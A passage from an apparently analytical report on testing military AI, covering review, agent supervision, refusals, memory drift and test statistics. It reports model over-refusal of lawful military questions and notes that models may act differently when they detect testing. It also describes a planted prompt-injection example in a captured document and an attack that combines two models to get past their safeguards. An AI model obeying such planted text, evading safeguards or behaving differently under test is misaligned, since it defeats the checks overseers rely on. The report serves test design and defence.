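Slower review also has drawbacks, and some uses of AI need very little review. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an American air force officer, cites a general who said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot may die if a true warning arrives half an hour late, but may only waste some fuel on a false one, so these warnings should not wait ten minutes for review just because strike recommendations need that long.

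### What a high approval rate means

Suppose analysts approve 99 per cent of a system's recommendations. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, they may be rejecting exactly the ones that are wrong. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, they are catching at most a tenth of its errors, because they reject one recommendation in 100 and ten in 100 are wrong. In general:

share of errors caught ≤ rejection rate / error rate

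An approval rate therefore means little until someone has measured the error rate separately. A lower approval rate is not necessarily a good sign either. These three analysts use a system that is right 90 per cent of the time:

| Analyst | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval rate | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 90% | 90% | 90% | 82.0% |
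| Looks carefully | 98% | 20% | 90.2% | 96.2% |

The second and third analysts have almost the same approval rate, but the second does more harm than the one who approves everything. A manager who ordered staff to reject more recommendations could easily end up with more analysts like the second.

Richard and colleagues point out that operators approve more recommendations both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit. They argue that once operators approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. They want commanders to measure how often operators reject recommendations and to record why. This is worth doing, but it misses the errors that operators accept. A second analyst should look for those errors by examining a random sample of approved recommendations without knowing what the operator decided.

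Testers can settle most of the remaining doubt by planting errors among the system's recommendations. If analysts approve 45 of 50 planted errors, they are a weak check, however good the system is. If they catch 45 and still approve 99 per cent of the real recommendations, the system is probably very good. The buyer might then ask whether the analysts would be more useful looking for what the system misses.

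### Supervising agents

Supervising an agent is harder than supervising the launcher finder, because the supervisor has to follow a series of actions and step in before one of them does damage. According to Richard and colleagues, the supervisor needs an accurate idea of what the agent is doing and will do next, the authority to stop it, and enough time. In studies of people supervising remote vehicles and similar systems, the time available was among the best predictors of how well they took over, and often mattered more than experience.

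Greater automation usually improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but it also leaves people less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation fails. A test that contains only routine work will therefore favour the most automated version. Testers need to plant failures and compare how long a supervisor takes to stop the agent with how long the agent takes to do something irreversible. If an agent sends an order 60 seconds after making a mistake, and supervisors stop it within 60 seconds in 70 per cent of trials, three in ten mistaken orders will go out. An automatic monitor that alerts supervisors could help them stop the agent sooner.

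Testers could also ask each supervisor to watch one agent, then two, four and eight, to find the number at which supervisors stop too small a share of failures to pass. They should run the test at the pace of the busiest period they expect. Richard and colleagues describe a system that reassigns tasks whenever a unit's status changes, so officers have the most decisions to check, and the least time for each, when the fighting is heaviest.

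Another of their examples is an agent that maintains a picture of the battlefield as officers change shifts. It passes on its own inferences along with sensor observations, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. Just after a handover, testers could ask officers to sort 20 items on the screen into those a sensor detected and those the agent inferred. An officer who gets only half of them right is doing no better than guessing and has little basis for deciding which items to question.

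Richard and colleagues do not assess whether current methods can show that people are able to supervise agents. Showing this would require experiments with human users, which their review does not cover. It would also require a stable measure of the agent's performance, because testers cannot tell whether an officer trusts the agent too much unless they know how often it is wrong. An agent that keeps memories may behave differently after a month in service, even if nobody has updated its software. Officers who learned how it behaved during the test would then be supervising a system they no longer know, and testers would have to measure the team again.

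## What must be added for general-purpose models and agents?

The Department of Defense's manual 5000.101 does not cover such an agent or the language model inside it. It excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error using rewards. The department planned to update the manual once test procedures for both had matured.

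Military staff already use general-purpose models and agents. More than 1.6 million Department of Defense personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for such models, in its first six months, and they set up hundreds of thousands of agents there, according to CDAO (2026). In June 2026 the department also launched Agent Network, whose agents will search intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the agents will go into command systems such as Maven. Government use of such models began earlier, and GAO examined 12 agencies, including the Department of Defense, that had publicly reported uses of generative AI in 2023 or 2024.

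Congress has ordered a framework for testing these models, which AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* says is due in June 2027. The department must form a team to write performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements for AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The team must then assess major systems by 2028, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* summarises another part of the law, which requires testing standards for public models that intelligence agencies run on classified networks. DAU's log of major policy changes lists no newer guide to AI testing. For now, a programme office that buys a language model has to adapt methods meant for narrower models or invent its own, and the 30-day rule gives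 it little time to do either.

### Choosing the tasks

The launcher finder has one job, so testers know what pictures to collect. An officer might ask a language model to summarise a report, translate a letter, look up a regulation and work out how much fuel a convoy needs. No test can cover everything people might ask, so testers have to choose the tasks, and their choice largely determines the score.

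Suppose a brigade's staff use an assistant like this:

| Task | Share of requests | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a report | 60% | 97% |
| Looking up a regulation | 30% | 90% |
| Translating a letter | 8% | 95% |
| Calculating fuel for a convoy | 2% | 55% |
| All requests | 100% | 93.9% |

The assistant would pass a requirement of 90 per cent, and a convoy could still run out of fuel.

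A sample of real requests is a good starting point, but it omits tasks that a brigade's staff will try only once they trust the assistant. Testers therefore also have to search for tasks at which the model is unreliable. They could ask quartermasters, lawyers and intelligence analysts to spend a day trying to get wrong answers from it, then sort the failures into types and write 100 new questions of each type to measure how common each failure is. The difficulty of a task for people doesn't reliably predict whether the model will fail, because a model that writes a decent plan may miscount the trucks in it. Once the brigade knows that the model is unreliable at a task, such as calculating fuel, it can forbid that use or give the calculation to ordinary software.

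NIST has taken a similar approach. Its August 2026 draft framework has four stages for building an evaluation around an organisation's own aims, rather than one test for everyone, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### Invented facts and inconsistent answers

A language model can produce a fluent answer that cites a regulation that does not exist. To measure this, testers need to include both questions with known answers and questions with no answer, and to count "I don't know" separately from mistakes. Suppose one model answers all 1,000 questions in a test and gets 850 right. Another gets 800 right and 40 wrong, and declines the other 160. The first has the higher accuracy, but 15 per cent of its answers are wrong, compared with 4.8 per cent of the second's. An officer who acts on answers without checking them would be much safer with the second.

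*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) used 1,047 military questions written by a model. Many were unanswerable, partly by accident, because they contained made-up terms or lacked essential details. One was about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment but didn't name a carrier. Among 31 public models, the share of replies that admitted a lack of knowledge ranged from zero to 12.4 per cent. FitzGerald and colleagues did not count the unanswerable questions, so their results can't be used to calculate how often the models invented answers, but a model that answered more of the questions was not necessarily better.

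Giving a model access to the right documents should reduce invented answers. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026) warns that these are more likely when a model relies only on public web data. Testers should therefore give the model the same documents that staff will have, and check whether the passages it cites support its answers. A real citation attached to a false claim is probably worse than no citation, because it discourages people from checking.

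Consistency needs its own test because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that repeated runs vary substantially even at settings that users expect to remove all randomness. Suppose two models both average 80 per cent on 100 questions, but one always gets the same 80 right while the other has an 80 per cent chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked. If testers ask every question five times, the first model will be right all five times on 80 questions, and the second on only about 33.

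The second model looks worse but is easier to improve. Asking it each question five times and taking the most common answer would raise its accuracy to at least 94 per cent, if the runs are independent. The same method would not improve the first model. Testers who run each question only once cannot detect this difference.

Testers should also reword the questions without changing the facts. One version might ask how much fuel 30 trucks need to travel 200 kilometres, while another says that 4,000 litres sounds about right and asks the model to confirm it. If the answer moves towards the suggested figure, the model could reinforce staff's mistakes instead of correcting them.

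### Hidden instructions and leaked secrets

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text. An enemy can exploit this by writing an instruction into a document that the model will later retrieve. For example, a captured supply list might contain an instruction for any AI system to leave a certain village out of its summary. Checking the document's format will not catch the instruction, because it is ordinary text.

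Testers can plant instructions of this kind in 200 documents and count how often the model follows them. They also have to measure how well the model does its normal work on those documents, since a filter that rejects every document would stop all the attacks but make the assistant useless. Even a low success rate may be too high. An attack that works once in 200 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of working at least once in 500 independent attempts, and an enemy can easily produce 500 documents.

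Leakage can occur without an attacker. Secrets may be in the assistant's training data, its memory or files that only some users may read. Testers can check for leaks by inventing 100 secrets, such as code names for fictitious exercises, and putting them in restricted files. They then log in as a user without access to those files and ask for the secrets directly, then ask for summaries of related material. Because the secrets appear nowhere else, any that the assistant reveals must have come from the files.

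An agent can also leak a secret without showing it to the user. If it looks up road conditions near a hidden fuel depot on a public website, the search reveals the depot's location. Testers should check for the planted secrets in everything the agent sends to outside tools, as well as in what appears on the screen.

### Refusals of lawful requests

Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and many ordinary military questions resemble them. A soldier who has to clear a building may need to know how people rig doors with explosives. FitzGerald and colleagues therefore had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that they thought a model might refuse. These are some of the results:

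| Model | Answered | Avoided the question | Refused | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 0.3% | 41.6% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 6.5% | 33.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 0.2% | 83.3% | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% | 0% |

The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to what a buyer would get now. In the two rows for Grok, though, one setting changed the share of answers from 58 to 17 per cent, so a test result applies to a model with particular settings, not to everything sold under its name.

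*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports very few refusals from 21 models, also mostly older ones, on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The results differ largely because Johns and colleagues removed violent wording from their questions, while the veterans looked for questions that would cause trouble. Neither result shows how often a model would refuse in daily use. If 2 per cent of a brigade's requests resembled the veterans' questions, and the model refused 95 per cent of those and nothing else, it would refuse 1.9 per cent of all requests. That rate might be tolerable for office work but disastrous for the unit clearing the building.

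Refusals are hard to score. When FitzGerald and colleagues asked a second model to judge every reply, it often marked full answers as refusals because the violent content set off its own safety training. They then searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't" and sent only the matches to the judge. This method probably misses some vague replies without such phrases. It also doesn't check whether an answer is right, so a model that confidently gave the soldier bad advice about explosives would count as having answered.

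FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military language models, and they want those models never to refuse. GAO notes that the department's strategy similarly calls for models free of usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications. But a model that helps with anything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of lawful requests. Testers should pair each lawful request with a similar unlawful one, such as a plan to attack a barracks and a plan to attack the hospital next to it, and report the refusal rate for each type.

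Knowing the law does not ensure that a model will refuse to break it. The best models in the test by Johns and colleagues averaged 95.4 per cent, but some of the questions were easy to guess. One asked about an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. The wrong answers were that any civilian deaths make an attack unlawful and that civilians have no protection at all. Someone who knew nothing about the law of war could pick the remaining answer.

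### Why agents strain the usual methods

An agent puts a model in a loop with tools and memory, so it can act on one answer and use the result in the next. Richard and colleagues studied how this affects military testing. They screened 26 public documents, extracted the 240 testing practices mentioned earlier, and examined what each one assumes about the system. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. The practices depend on eight assumptions, and agents weaken all of them.

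| What testers assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one case can represent many | Put together new actions as it works |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Choose its own sources |
| The set of connected tools and databases is fixed | Gain new tools and partners after the test |
| Repeated runs are independent samples from a stable process | Let a small early difference change every later step |
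| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Store information that changes its behaviour |
| The goal stays the same | Reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Pass on free text that other agents interpret |
| An operator can supervise the system | Act too fast or too obscurely for that |

The first assumption lets testers of ordinary software try one case from each class and skip the rest. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends how to allocate units. In one case, it moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. In another, an hour before the main attack begins, it moves the unit screening that attack and leaves the attackers exposed. Both cases reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and try only the harmless one.

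In another of their examples, a planning agent assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents. Each returns a plan that is sound on its own, but the supply plan assumes that the brigade will be north of the river on Tuesday and the strike plan assumes that it will be south. Testing the three agents separately would not reveal the conflict. Staff officers might once have noticed it when they talked to each other, but the planning agent has replaced those conversations.

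Combining models can also undo their safeguards, so accurate certificates for each model can miss the risk of using them together. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who used two models together got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak point is drawing conclusions about a system in service from its test results. Even if an agent passes every required test, there may be little basis for expecting it to behave the same way in the field.

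### Judging the sequence of actions

Suppose an agent has to get fuel to a battalion by dawn, and the fuel arrives in 92 of 100 trials. In 11 of those 92, the agent took the fuel from a field hospital or sent an order before an officer had approved it. Only 81 trials were acceptable, but a test that measured only whether the fuel arrived would count all 92 as successes.

To find such cases, testers have to record each action, including which tool the agent used, with what instructions and in what order. They can then write rules that every acceptable sequence must obey, such as "no order leaves before approval" or "hospital stocks never fall below two days' supply", and use a program to check the records. This is more practical than comparing each record with one correct sequence, because there may be dozens of good ways to deliver fuel.

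Some faults are hard to express as rules, so developers also use language models to judge the records. Richard and colleagues report several weaknesses in these judges. No judge did well on every type of task in the first benchmark to compare model judges with human experts. Verdicts can change when someone rewords the scoring instructions without changing their meaning. In one study, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. A model judge is therefore useful for deciding which records a person should read first, but it is a poor basis for certifying a system.

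Testers also need to run whole tasks instead of calculating the result from single steps, because failures in a sequence are rarely independent. If they were, an agent that succeeds at each of 20 steps 99 per cent of the time would complete about 82 per cent of tasks without a fault. But an agent that misreads the map at step two may make 18 further moves that are each reasonable given its misreading, or it may notice the mistake at step five and recover.

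### How memory makes test results expire

Engineers normally retest a system after someone changes it, but when only an agent's memory changes, the version number still matches the test certificate and nothing prompts a new test. For example, an agent that stored "the eastern bridge is reliable" in March, after ten successful crossings, may prefer the eastern route in April even when newer reports advise against it.

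Wiping the memory every night would solve this, but memory may be the reason for buying the agent. Richard and colleagues describe another method, in which testers keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed and give both versions the same sample of live requests. Suppose the two versions differ materially on 60 of 500 requests. Two fresh copies of the agent would also differ on some by chance. If the fresh copies differ on 20, the other 40 or so differences probably reflect what the agent has stored since the test. These may be improvements, so analysts have to look at them before deciding whether the agent needs a new test or a shorter memory.

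The frozen copy matters because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline. If accuracy falls by one percentage point a week, and the alarm sounds only when accuracy is five points lower than the week before, accuracy will drop from 90 to 70 per cent in 20 weeks without triggering it.

To find out which memories affect the agent's decisions, testers can change what it has stored and keep everything else the same. For example, they can delete the note about the bridge and see whether the agent still chooses the eastern route. They should also test corrections, because an officer may tell the agent that the bridge has collapsed while the old information remains in a summary, a half-finished plan or another agent's notes. Testers could correct 50 facts and check after five minutes how many current plans still depend on the old versions. If six do, the brigade cannot rely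 on telling the agent only once.

### Claims that testing can still support

Richard and colleagues think testing can still support claims about agents, but they argue that narrower claims must replace broad ones such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". Judging sequences of actions would support one of these narrower claims. They also describe three others.

A buyer can limit the claim to one role and set of conditions, such as planning road supply for one brigade, with five named databases and no power to send orders. Makers of self-driving cars similarly declare the roads, weather and speeds for which a car is suitable. But war is harder to describe in advance than a road network, and an enemy will try to push the agent outside the declared limits.

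Engineers can also put some limits into ordinary software that checks each action before the agent carries it out. A rule that no unit may leave the screening force without an officer's approval would have stopped the dangerous reassignment, if someone had thought of it beforehand. Testers can try 500 forbidden actions and count how many get through, then try 500 permitted ones and count how many the software blocks. "Respect the commander's intent" is too vague for the software to check, so this method enforces specific limits but leaves most of the agent's judgement untested.

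The last of the three claims concerns how much results vary between runs. Testers give the agent the same task many times, with the same model, tools and starting memory, and report the spread. If a planning agent takes nine minutes on average but more than 20 in one run out of six, a staff that has only 20 minutes needs to know how often the agent will take longer than that.

Richard and colleagues relied on public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, so classified programmes may already do some of what they found missing. They ran no experiments, but inferred the problem with each assumption from how agents work. Many of the remedies come from preprints and have not been tried in military command. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that old methods are enough, but it cannot show how often those methods would mislead a buyer, or by how much.

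What must be added will depend heavily on the agent's design. An agent that reads the same five databases every day, starts each shift with an empty memory and only drafts orders for an officer to send breaks few of the eight assumptions. A buyer who cannot test a more capable version could field this limited one first. Security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave similar advice in guidance that CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced in May. In a passage quoted by the software company TinyFish, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" until evaluation methods mature, and to prioritise reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

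### Who tests these models for governments

Much of the government testing in the United States depends on companies' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, arranges voluntary tests with developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes evaluation software, which FitzGerald and colleagues used in their refusal tests.

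Developers can train a model on a public test, either deliberately or by accident when they collect data from the web. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a platform, opened in July 2026, that avoids this by keeping the test data private. An organisation supplies a task and a dataset that nobody else can get. Developers submit their models to NIST, which runs them in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Developers can then compare their models with rivals' on the same data without seeing it.

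The platform is still small. It began with three tests and results from one model, though NIST hopes to have hundreds. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first tasks, which involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. For an army, skill at reading images of quantum devices is almost no evidence that a model can plan a convoy. The platform could be more useful if an agency supplied its own questions and had NIST try several models on them. NIST protects what it receives as controlled unclassified information, which would probably suit a welfare office or a supply depot but rules out secret intelligence.

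A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, even if the questions were kept secret. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in service.

In March 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were seeking a common test system that could assess any company's AI, with benchmarks written for government work. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) adds that the system should audit agents safely and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. That comparison would improve on a list of model scores.

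## How much testing is enough?

In 1994, two professional societies held a symposium on how much testing American weapons need. In *Determining How Much Testing is Enough* (2021), a review from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Medlin, Avery and colleagues found that there was still no simple answer. They warn that counting test runs is not enough, because testers learn more from realistic runs with complete data. But even perfectly realistic trials can't support a claim if there are too few of them, and a buyer can calculate the minimum number.

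### What a score of 90 out of 100 supports

Suppose the launcher finder detects 90 of 100 launchers. Its true recall, meaning the share it would find in an endless supply of similar pictures, may well differ from 90 per cent. The Wilson interval contains every true rate *p* that would make this score unsurprising, in the sense that

|0.90 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 100)

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 83 to 94 per cent. If testers calculated such an interval for many different tests, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

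| Launchers in the test | Interval if the system finds 90% | Launchers it must find to put the whole interval above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83–94% | 96 |
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 919 |
| 10,000 | 89–91% | 9,059 |

A requirement of "90 per cent recall" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the score or the whole interval must reach 90 per cent. If only the score must, a system with a true recall of 88 per cent has a one in three chance of passing a test with 100 launchers. If the whole interval must, a system with a true recall of 93 per cent will fail that test about five times in six. A larger test is needed to distinguish reliably between these two systems.

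The main American rules for buying software require a test strategy but include little about statistical pass marks for AI, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). CDAO's separate guidance covers AI metrics in more detail.

### Tests without a failure

When failures should be very rare, testers often ask how many trials a system must complete without any. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95 per cent confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, testers need a test that a system failing exactly that often would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

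0.999<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 trials. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, so testers need about 3/*p* trials without a failure. This is called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can say that the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. After 300, for instance, it is probably below 1 per cent.

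Good systems can easily fail this test. A system that fails once in 2,000 trials, half as often as the limit allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. A buyer can make the test fairer by running about 4,740 trials and allowing one failure, or about 6,300 and allowing two, but has to choose the number of allowed failures before testing starts.

Developers usually fix a system after it fails, and the count of failure-free trials should then start again. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to become confident it hasn't is to run the software for a long time. Repeated submissions also give a vendor more chances to pass by luck. If the test requires 3,000 trials without a failure, and a vendor submits ten versions that each fail on average once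 in 1,000 trials, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

### Pictures from the same flight

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but pictures from one flight share the same light, haze and camera settings. If the system misses a launcher in one picture, it will probably miss launchers in others.

If each flight provides *m* pictures and results from the same flight have correlation *ρ*, then 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* pictures provide as much information as one independent trial. This number is called the design effect. The correlation is 0 if results from one flight are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if the system gets either every picture from a flight right or every one wrong.

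Suppose the air force has 3,000 pictures, 100 from each of 30 flights, and the correlation between pictures from the same flight is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the pictures count as about 144 independent trials. If the system gets 2,700 of the pictures right, the interval for its accuracy runs from 84 to 94 per cent. Testers who ignored the correlation would report 89 to 91 per cent.

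| Flights | Pictures per flight | Total pictures | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 144 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 149 |
| 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 278 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,071 |

Taking ten times as many pictures on the same flights adds almost nothing. If money is short, the air force should pay for more flights and take fewer pictures on each.

A test without any failures is especially easy to misread. After 3,000 clean pictures, the rule of three seems to put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but if those pictures are equivalent to only 144 independent trials, the limit is about 2 per cent. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a test without failures, because every result is the same. They have to take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

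### Why trials cannot rule out rare disasters

Suppose an air force wants to show that its system would recommend striking a school in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases. It would need about 300,000 independent trials without such a mistake. At 50 trials a day, this would take more than 16 years.

Kalra and Paddock made the same argument about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the think tank RAND. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars caused deaths at about the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

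By 1993, researchers on critical software had concluded that testing could not feasibly demonstrate very high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program that must fail in no more than one in a billion ten-hour missions. At that failure rate, testers running ten copies continuously would wait 114,155 years on average to see one failure. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, there is only an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing.

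Knowing how engineers built a system can add confidence, but less than vendors might hope. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes, that is 90 per cent. Removing faults one by one also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military command system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times the average reached by then.

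Self-driving cars now have much longer records. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's taxis had driven over 220 million miles without a driver by March 2026, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers had on the same routes. This is strong evidence of safety on mapped city streets, but much of it comes from cars already in public use. Over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta alone, Waymo (2026) found a statistically significant fall in crashes that set off airbags, but estimated that human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. An average human driver would have about a 30 per cent chance of covering that distance without such a crash, so a perfect record there would be weak evidence about the worst crashes.

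An army cannot easily collect evidence this way. Most miles of city driving resemble earlier ones, while a war may last three weeks and be unlike the previous one. Any mistaken strikes during those weeks would also be the harm that testing was supposed to prevent.

### What simulation adds

Military AI may need thousands of simulated sorties before testers can be statistically confident in it, according to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025). Simulation is cheap and lets testers try dangerous scenarios, such as launchers placed beside schools, without endangering anyone, but its value depends on how closely they have checked it against reality.

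Suppose the system completes 100,000 simulated flights without a failure. If the simulation were perfect, the failure rate would probably be below 3 in 100,000. To check the simulation, testers repeat 200 randomly chosen scenes with real aircraft, and the results agree every time. By the rule of three, real and simulated results could still differ in up to 1.5 per cent of scenes, and each difference could be a real failure that the simulation missed. From these results alone, testers can therefore claim only that the real failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent, and another million simulated flights would not lower that limit. To claim a lower rate, they need more real flights or independent evidence that the simulation is accurate, such as measurements of how the camera responds to haze.

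In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument and reached a similar view. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but doubts about the test equipment and the program that checks each answer had become more important.

Medlin and colleagues recommend checking simulations against live tests throughout a programme, and cite two American cases as warnings. The F-35 fighter programme planned to rely heavily on simulation, and delays in building the simulation helped delay the completion of operational testing. The simulation for the navy's Aegis combat system had problems that limited its use in operational testing.

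### Drawing test cases from a model of the operational domain

Even thousands of independent trials can give a misleading score if the mix of conditions is wrong. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes describing the whole operational domain as a probability distribution and drawing test cases from it. The main example is a system that detects obstacles in front of a driverless train:

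1. Engineers list what the train may meet, such as signals, road crossings and bad weather, and divide each property into classes. Wind, for example, may be calm, weak, moderate or strong.
2. They give each class a probability, using published statistics where possible. In the example, 40 per cent of track is freight line and 10 per cent is urban.
3. They describe how properties depend on one another. High-speed lines, for instance, tend to have long, straight sections.
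4. Software combines these descriptions into one distribution and draws scenes from it at random.
5. A simulator turns each scene into pictures. If the scene calls for a "fast" vehicle, which means 50 to 150 kilometres per hour, the software might pick 87.
6. Testers run the number of cases they calculated in advance, then compare the failure rate with the limit.

For the last step, Wiesbrock uses a standard formula. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* the rate the developer expects. Then

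*n* ≥ (*z*<sub>α</sub>√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*<sub>β</sub>√(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)))² / (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*)²

If the buyer accepts a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a system that is as good as the developer expects, and a 5 per cent risk of accepting one whose miss rate is at the allowed limit, both *z* values are 1.645. If a system for finding launchers may miss at most 10 per cent of them and the developer expects it to miss 5 per cent, testers need 291 launchers. If it may miss at most 1 in 1,000 and the developer expects half that rate, they need about 31,500.

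This stopping rule prevents testers from stopping as soon as the score looks good. The buyer and vendor can also debate the model's specific assumptions before testing starts. If the buyer thinks snow will be twice as common as the model assumes, they can change one number and reweight the existing results.

No one has yet tested the method thoroughly on a real AI system, which Wiesbrock names as the next step, though a research project has used a rudimentary version to prepare tests of an obstacle detector for trains. Many of the probabilities in the published example are simple assumptions, and the model leaves out some obvious links, such as drivers slowing down near a crossing. Ideally, engineers would keep dividing the classes until the system was equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible in practice, but argues that a rough model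 is better than none.

For an army, the most serious weakness is that an enemy can change the probabilities. Suppose the launcher finder detects 95 per cent of uncovered launchers and 20 per cent of those under netting. If 0.5 per cent of launchers in the model are under netting, expected recall is 94.6 per cent. If the enemy then covers half its launchers, recall falls to 57.5 per cent. A larger sample from the original model would have given a more precise estimate of the 94.6 per cent, but would not have predicted the fall.

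Army testers should therefore use probabilities only for conditions the enemy does not control, such as cloud. For camouflage and decoys, they should search for the worst case. The air force in this example would then have seen the 20 per cent figure before the enemy bought any netting.

### Claims, evidence and argument

A buyer with results from field trials, simulations, attack tests and experiments with analysts still has to decide what they show together. An assurance case is a structured argument that links such evidence to a claim about the system in use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025), written mostly by CDAO staff, proposes the same main claim for every system: within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life.

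That claim is too broad to test until someone specifies the scope, outcomes and risks. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to state which ones it covers. For the launcher finder, part of the case might support this claim: "In clear daylight over desert, analysts using version 4 will find at least 80 per cent of launchers in the photographs."

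| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system finds at least 90% of launchers | It found 930 of 1,000, two on each of 500 flights. With a correlation of 0.2, the interval is 91–95%. |
| Analysts confirm at least 91% of the launchers it finds | Forty analysts confirmed 380 of 400, ten each. With a correlation of 0.05, the interval is 92–97%. |
| The tests resemble service | Testers used version 4, the service camera, ordinary squadron analysts and flights made after training ended. |
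| Launchers still look the same | Analysts search a random sample of unmarked photographs every week. |

The argument is the reasoning for why this evidence is enough. If the first two supporting claims are true, the team finds at least 0.90 × 0.91 = 82 per cent of launchers. The third and fourth claims are the reasons to expect the same result in service. If the enemy starts using netting, the fourth claim is no longer true and the air force cannot rely on the case until it has tested the system again. The case does not cover false alarms, so it cannot justify using the system to choose targets.

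The argument is the easiest of the three parts to neglect. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument create only the appearance of assurance. Kapusta and colleagues describe how this can happen when separate teams approve separate parts of a robot. A safety board finds the machinery reliable and a security team checks for ordinary software flaws, but neither asks whether a manipulated picture could make the robot move dangerously.

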